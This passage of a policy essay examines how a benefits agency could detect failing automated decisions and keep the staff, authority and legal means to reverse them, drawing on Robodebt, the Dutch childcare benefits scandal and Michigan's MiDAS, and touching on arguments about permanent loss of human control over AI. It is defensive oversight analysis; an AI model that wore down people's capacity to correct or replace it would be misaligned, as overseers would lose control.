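None of this stops a government from closing a monitor. A charity that advises claimants could keep its own smaller record by re-deciding refused claims when people agree to share their files. These people wouldn't be a random sample, so the error rate the charity found might be much higher than the true one. But if its rate and the official one rose and fell together for years, and then the charity's kept rising while the official one stayed flat, outsiders would have good reason to ask for the original files.

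## Correcting course while people still can

An alarm helps claimants only if it goes off while people can still fix the problem. The correction window is the time left in which they have the authority, skill and means to reverse a change. An alarm is useful if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to repair < correction window

Suppose that when the software's error rate starts to rise, 120 of the benefits agency's officials can still decide claims without it, and ten of them leave each quarter. The last will be gone after 12 quarters. With samples of 400 refusals, the monitor takes five quarters to detect the rise. An inquiry takes another four, and training enough staff to take the work back takes six more. The total of 15 quarters is too long, because training would begin with only 30 experienced officials left to teach, and the last of them would leave halfway through.

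Samples of 1,600 refusals cut detection time to three quarters, and a response agreed in advance cuts decision time to one. The total is then ten quarters, and training starts while the agency still has 80 experienced officials. Neither change is enough by itself, because the larger samples alone bring the total to 13 quarters and the agreed response alone brings it to 12, which leaves no margin. If the error rate rises by a point a quarter until the repair is complete, the agency wrongly refuses 13,750 extra people in ten quarters, compared with about 30,000 in 15.

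The agency could also lengthen the window by persuading some officials to stay. If seven left each quarter instead of ten, the last would leave after 17 quarters. Even the slow response would then fit within it, although far more people would lose money in the meantime.

### Three older automated systems

Three governments have had to reverse automated systems that harmed large numbers of people. These systems used fixed rules or simple risk scores rather than today's AI, but the cases show how long officials take to notice a problem, decide what to do and repair the damage.

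Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim. Unless she could disprove this, often years later, the government would demand money back.

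Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted by the Tasmanian Times as *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Pilots in 2015 showed that only about 40% of people responded to the department, so most could expect a debt by default. The scheme launched fully in September 2016. Within four months the media were full of stories about false debts, and by 27 January 2017 the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but it continued until November 2019. The government had expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion, mostly through this scheme, so stopping would have left its budget short.

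Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the total at about 433,000 people and at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts. Up to three-quarters of those people therefore got their debts after the problem became public.

Appeals could have ended the scheme much earlier. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department corrected the debts in those cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging. The rulings were unpublished, which made them easier to ignore. The Canberra Times reports that 114 other decisions accepted averaging, though the commissioner found that they had not considered the relevant law. The national ombudsman also investigated, with a good deal of input from the department, and reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts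 from the information available. Ministers and officials then cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Lawsuits finally forced the change. In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, which provides free legal help, challenged a debt of over A$3,700 against a former student. Within a week the department cut it to about A$600, and it later accepted that there was no debt, so the court never ruled on averaging, according to Pro Bono Australia. Correcting one person's debt had left the faulty rule in place. In a second former student's case, a court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

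In the Netherlands, the tax office made parents repay whole years of childcare benefit over small mistakes or unproven suspicions of fraud. From 2013, software scored applications for risk, but officials demanded the repayments, so this case is weaker evidence about automation than the other two. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, warned that it had treated parents unlawfully, and the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of more than 200 families. It took pressure from a parents' lawyer, journalists and members of parliament to make the government act. In *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges that the state caused "unprecedented injustice". Palmen, by then a government minister, signed the accompanying progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

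Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud automatically from October 2013 to August 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2023). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the system's conclusions. A 2017 review covered 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people and reversed 85% of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, gives an error rate of 93%, which probably covers a different set of cases. Some of the accused lost their homes. When claimants sued, their lawyers discovered that the state had no evidence for its accusations. Because 85% of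 the findings were wrong, having someone independently re-decide just 50 of them would have exposed the problem.

| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | MiDAS, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Pilots in 2015, full launch in September 2016 | Risk scoring from 2013, harsh repayment demands earlier | October 2013 |
| First warnings | Late 2014 inside government, December 2016 in public | 2017 at the latest | 2015 at the latest |
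| End | November 2019 | 2019 to 2020 | August 2015 |
| Official admission | November 2019 | 2019 | 2017 |
| Compensation to date | A$746 million in refunds, A$112 million paid in 2022, A$475 million more approved in 2026 | Over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 | US$20.8 million in refunds, US$20 million settlement |
| Who forced the change | Claimants and legal aid lawyers | Parents, a lawyer, journalists and members of parliament | Claimants, their lawyers and state legislators |

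In Australia, the public learned of the problem about one quarter after the full launch, but the government took another 11 quarters to stop. The four quarters that the invented agency allows for its inquiry look optimistic by comparison.

Compensation took even longer. Michigan was able to start paying its settlement in early 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended, according to the Michigan Attorney General (2024). The Australian government began refunding the Robodebt debts themselves in 2020, but the last payments are due in July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme stopped. The Dutch intend to finish in late 2027, according to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament.

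In all three cases people still had working courts, a free press and officials who could do the job, so they could still correct course despite the delays. Any similar failures that nobody exposed would be missing from this list, so typical delays may be longer.

### What could close the window

In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to take decisions back from AI. The AI systems might hold the authority and not return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, or removing the systems might be too costly and complex.

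For the benefits agency, authority is probably the easiest of these to recover. If parliament makes the software's decisions final, it can later repeal that law. Repeal becomes harder if ministers and legislators rely on the same software to judge whether the law is working.

Skills can disappear faster than staff retire, because few people will learn work they expect the software to take over. The monitor should therefore count trainees as well as experienced staff.

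Changing how an institution uses its software can be much quicker than replacing it. Michigan spent $52 million on MiDAS. The agency stopped the system's automatic fraud findings within two years, but in January 2024 its director still referred to the "existing computer system", and the agency hoped to have a replacement running by 2025. Indiana probably found it easier to abandon its automated welfare offices because caseworkers were still doing the job in 33 counties.

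Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone is not a permanent loss of control. People may still have the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Control is permanently lost only when people have no realistic way to regain it. By this reasoning, an agency where software makes 95% of decisions could still have plenty of time to correct course, while one where software makes 50% could have almost none.

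### Measuring how much of the window is left

The most direct test is a reversal drill, in which people temporarily take the work back from AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that staff regularly do their underlying task without AI and that organisations rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. Their aim is to preserve the skills of people who oversee AI, but the same exercise would show whether those people could do the AI's work themselves.

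The agency has 40 offices, each receiving about 480 claims a week. For one week, the monitor has the staff at one office decide every claim without the software. It records how many they finish on time, estimates how many they get wrong by having claims independently decided again, and lists anything they needed but didn't have. The staff might discover that the tax office now sends income records in a format only the software can read.

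If the staff finish 290 of the 480 claims this year and 150 two years later, their capacity has fallen from 60% to 31%. At that rate, the agency has about two more years before it runs out. This forecast is crude, but it is based on what people actually did.

A drill shouldn't leave claimants worse off. The software can keep running in the background, and the agency can use the awards it calculates for any claims the staff don't reach. The monitor should pick the office at random and give little notice, or managers will bring in their best people from elsewhere.

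A staff count is cheaper, but the agency has to compare it with the amount of work. At two hours a claim, an official can decide 180 claims a quarter. Taking back all 250,000 decisions would require about 1,390 officials, far more than the agency has. Taking back only the 26,000 or so claims that the software would refuse would require about 145. On the ten-quarter plan, 20 of the original 120 officials would still be there at the end, so the agency would need to train about 125 more. The count should include only officials who have recently passed a test on old files without the software, so if 80 have the right job title but only 55 pass, the count is 55.

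The monitor also needs to know what the agency could legally do tomorrow. It can record who may order a stop, how much notice the supplier must get, and whether the agency owns its data and rules in a form that another supplier could use. One way to test whether the agency could use its right to switch suppliers in practice is to give a second supplier 1,000 old claims and see whether it can process them.

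People outside the agency may have to force a change, so their powers matter too:

- **Voting.** If elections come every four years and the alarm goes off in the third quarter, the chance that one falls in the nine quarters left is only 9 in 16. An election may not help anyway, because the people an agency harms are usually a small minority. Australia held one in May 2019, more than two years after the Robodebt outcry, and the government responsible won.
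- **Suing.** The monitor can track how long a case takes to produce a ruling and how many refused claimants can get a lawyer. Access to documents also matters. Australia's first class action settlement came before a public inquiry released thousands of internal papers. Those papers led to a second settlement with more than four times as much compensation.
- **Striking.** The relevant measure is whether payments and refusals would continue if the staff walked out.
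- **Leaving.** An insurer's customers can switch if another company will accept them, and a marketplace's sellers can move if they don't lose all their reviews. The monitor can count how many try and how many succeed. Claimants can't choose another benefits agency, so they depend more on courts and elections.

### Responses agreed in advance

An inquiry takes the agency four quarters because it has to find the cause, assign responsibility and propose a remedy before anyone acts. Much of this work can wait until temporary measures are in place. The agency and the monitor can agree on those measures while the figures still look good and no manager's reputation is at stake.

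| Response | What it would mean at the agency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum human participation | A person decides every claim that the software would refuse | It needs skilled staff, and tired reviewers may just sign |
| Automatic expiry | The software's permission to refuse claims ends each year unless parliament renews it | Renewal can become routine |
| Halt on further automation | The software takes on no new work, and no experienced staff are dismissed | Existing mistakes continue |
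| Compensation | Anyone the agency wrongly refused gets $500 as well as the money owed | It comes after the harm |

A halt is the easiest measure to impose quickly. It also leaves more time to correct course, because the people who could take the work back stay in their jobs. But claimants will keep losing money until the agency changes how it handles refusals.

Critics normally have to prove that a system is harmful before anyone stops it, but if permission to use the system expires automatically, the agency must show that it works to keep using it. Permission must expire early enough to leave time for repair. Rebuilding the staff takes six quarters of the 12-quarter window, so it must start by the end of the sixth quarter. Permission that lasted two years would expire too late, while yearly expiry would leave two quarters to spare.

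Renewal votes would not catch every problem. If Robodebt had needed yearly renewal after its full launch, the first vote would have come in September 2017, five months after the ombudsman's favourable report, and parliament might well have renewed the scheme. The second would have come a month after outside lawyers told the government, in draft advice, that averaging was not permissible. The government never had the advice finalised, so a renewal vote would have helped only if the law had also required the government to disclose such advice.

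Compensation gives an agency a financial reason to avoid mistakes, but it can also discourage the agency from looking for those it has made. In the year when the agency wrongly refuses 24,000 people and corrects 6,000 of those cases, paying $500 per person costs it $3 million. If it found everyone, it would pay $12 million. The monitor could remove this incentive by charging the agency for all of the estimated 24,000 people and using the money to find those the agency missed.

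Flat payments are faster than individually assessed ones but less precise, since they can exceed one person's loss and fall far short of another's. The Robodebt settlement offers many people a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750. All fixed payments are expected by February 2027, while individually assessed claims may take until July 2028. The Dutch government set a minimum payment of €30,000, and about 60% of the parents it recognised as victims received exactly that after a full assessment, according to answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

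The agency can combine these measures. When the alarm goes off, the halt takes effect that week. Experienced officials start deciding the riskiest refusals within a month, and training begins within the quarter. The inquiry into the cause continues separately. The minister can cancel the plan but has to publish the reasons. The decision could then take one quarter instead of four.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that Australia consider having a body audit automated decisions, that departments make their algorithms available to independent experts, and that important tribunal rulings be published. These steps should speed up detection. But most of the delay in Robodebt came after detection, so an audit body would also need a response, agreed in advance, that its findings could trigger.

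### Objections to slowing down

Keeping people in reserve costs money, and Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions that resist automation to lose out to those that don't. The benefits agency could manage the cost. Using software instead of caseworkers saves it $38 a decision, or $38 million a year. If caseworkers decided 5% of claims to keep up their skills, the agency would give up $1.9 million of that saving. An insurer would find the cost harder to bear because its rivals can undercut it. A regulator could make human reserves a condition of every insurer's licence, but that would not bind companies abroad or rival governments, so the objection is still strong between countries.

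Slowing automation can also deprive people of its benefits. Software may pay valid claims in minutes, and a claimant who needs rent money shouldn't have to wait because the agency is making mistakes about somebody else. The agency can largely avoid this by having officials take over only the refusals and letting the software continue to make awards. Sometimes, though, the software will be more accurate than the officials. If they get 20% of refusals wrong working alone and the software gets 15% wrong, replacing it would hurt claimants. The agency should then train officials on old cases until they are at least as accurate as the software.

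A more ambitious version of this objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI becomes more reliable at doing what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Even if those advances come, the agency would need evidence that its own software was that reliable, and people able to judge the evidence.

False alarms are expensive only if they trigger an expensive response. Suppose a false alarm halts new automation for two quarters and delays the transfer of 50,000 decisions a quarter to software. The agency would lose $3.8 million in savings, or about $130,000 a year if false alarms happen about once every 30 years. Responding to real drift in 10 quarters instead of 15 would spare about 16,000 people a wrong refusal. The tradeoff would be worse if every minor indicator could trigger a halt, so only the few main ones should.

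The hardest objection concerns people who are happy to delegate. Most claimants would probably choose automatic payments over forms and interviews, and it would be patronising to call that a loss. Boudreaux points out that each decision to delegate can make sense, yet thousands or millions of them can leave no human really deciding anything. A claimant who chooses automatic payment doesn't mean to abolish the office where other people contest refusals. Drills keep that office working while letting the claimant keep automatic payment. They don't settle whether a society may knowingly give up its ability to reverse course, since people born later would have to live with the result.

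### When quarterly figures are too slow

The agency's 12-quarter window suits gradual changes in software and staffing, but AI has been improving faster than that. In late 2025, Anthropic's programming tool doubled its success rate on the staff's hardest tasks in less than two quarters. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, which widens whenever the systems improve faster than the controls. They caution that there is no agreed unit for measuring either capability or control, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is already inadequate. But an agency can at least compare how often its software changes with how often anyone checks it.

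If the supplier updates the software every six weeks, a quarterly error rate mixes the results of two or more versions. A bad update could do most of its harm before the figure is published, and a good update in the same quarter could hide that harm in the average. A yearly survey could miss the problem entirely. Weekly reporting alone doesn't solve this, because a sample of 1,600 refusals a quarter is only about 123 a week, which gives a margin of error of more than five percentage points around a 10% error rate.

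A replay test is faster. Before each update goes live, the monitor runs 2,000 past claims with known correct answers through the current and new versions of the software. If 60 results change, four officials can check them in about a week. If 45 of the 60 are worse, the agency should hold back the update. The monitor should keep the test claims secret and replace them regularly so that the supplier can't tune the software to them. Replay tests won't show how the software handles new kinds of claims, so quarterly re-decision is still necessary.

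Staffing can change even faster than software. Suppose 80 experienced officials remain after four quarters, and the ten-quarter plan is on schedule. Then a better model becomes available, and the agency dismisses 60 of them in a month. At the usual rate of departure, the last 20 will be gone two quarters later, well before their replacements finish training. With a quarterly staff count, the monitor would learn of the dismissals only after they had happened. The agency should therefore have to give the monitor 90 days' notice before it dismisses anyone who can still do the work without the software.
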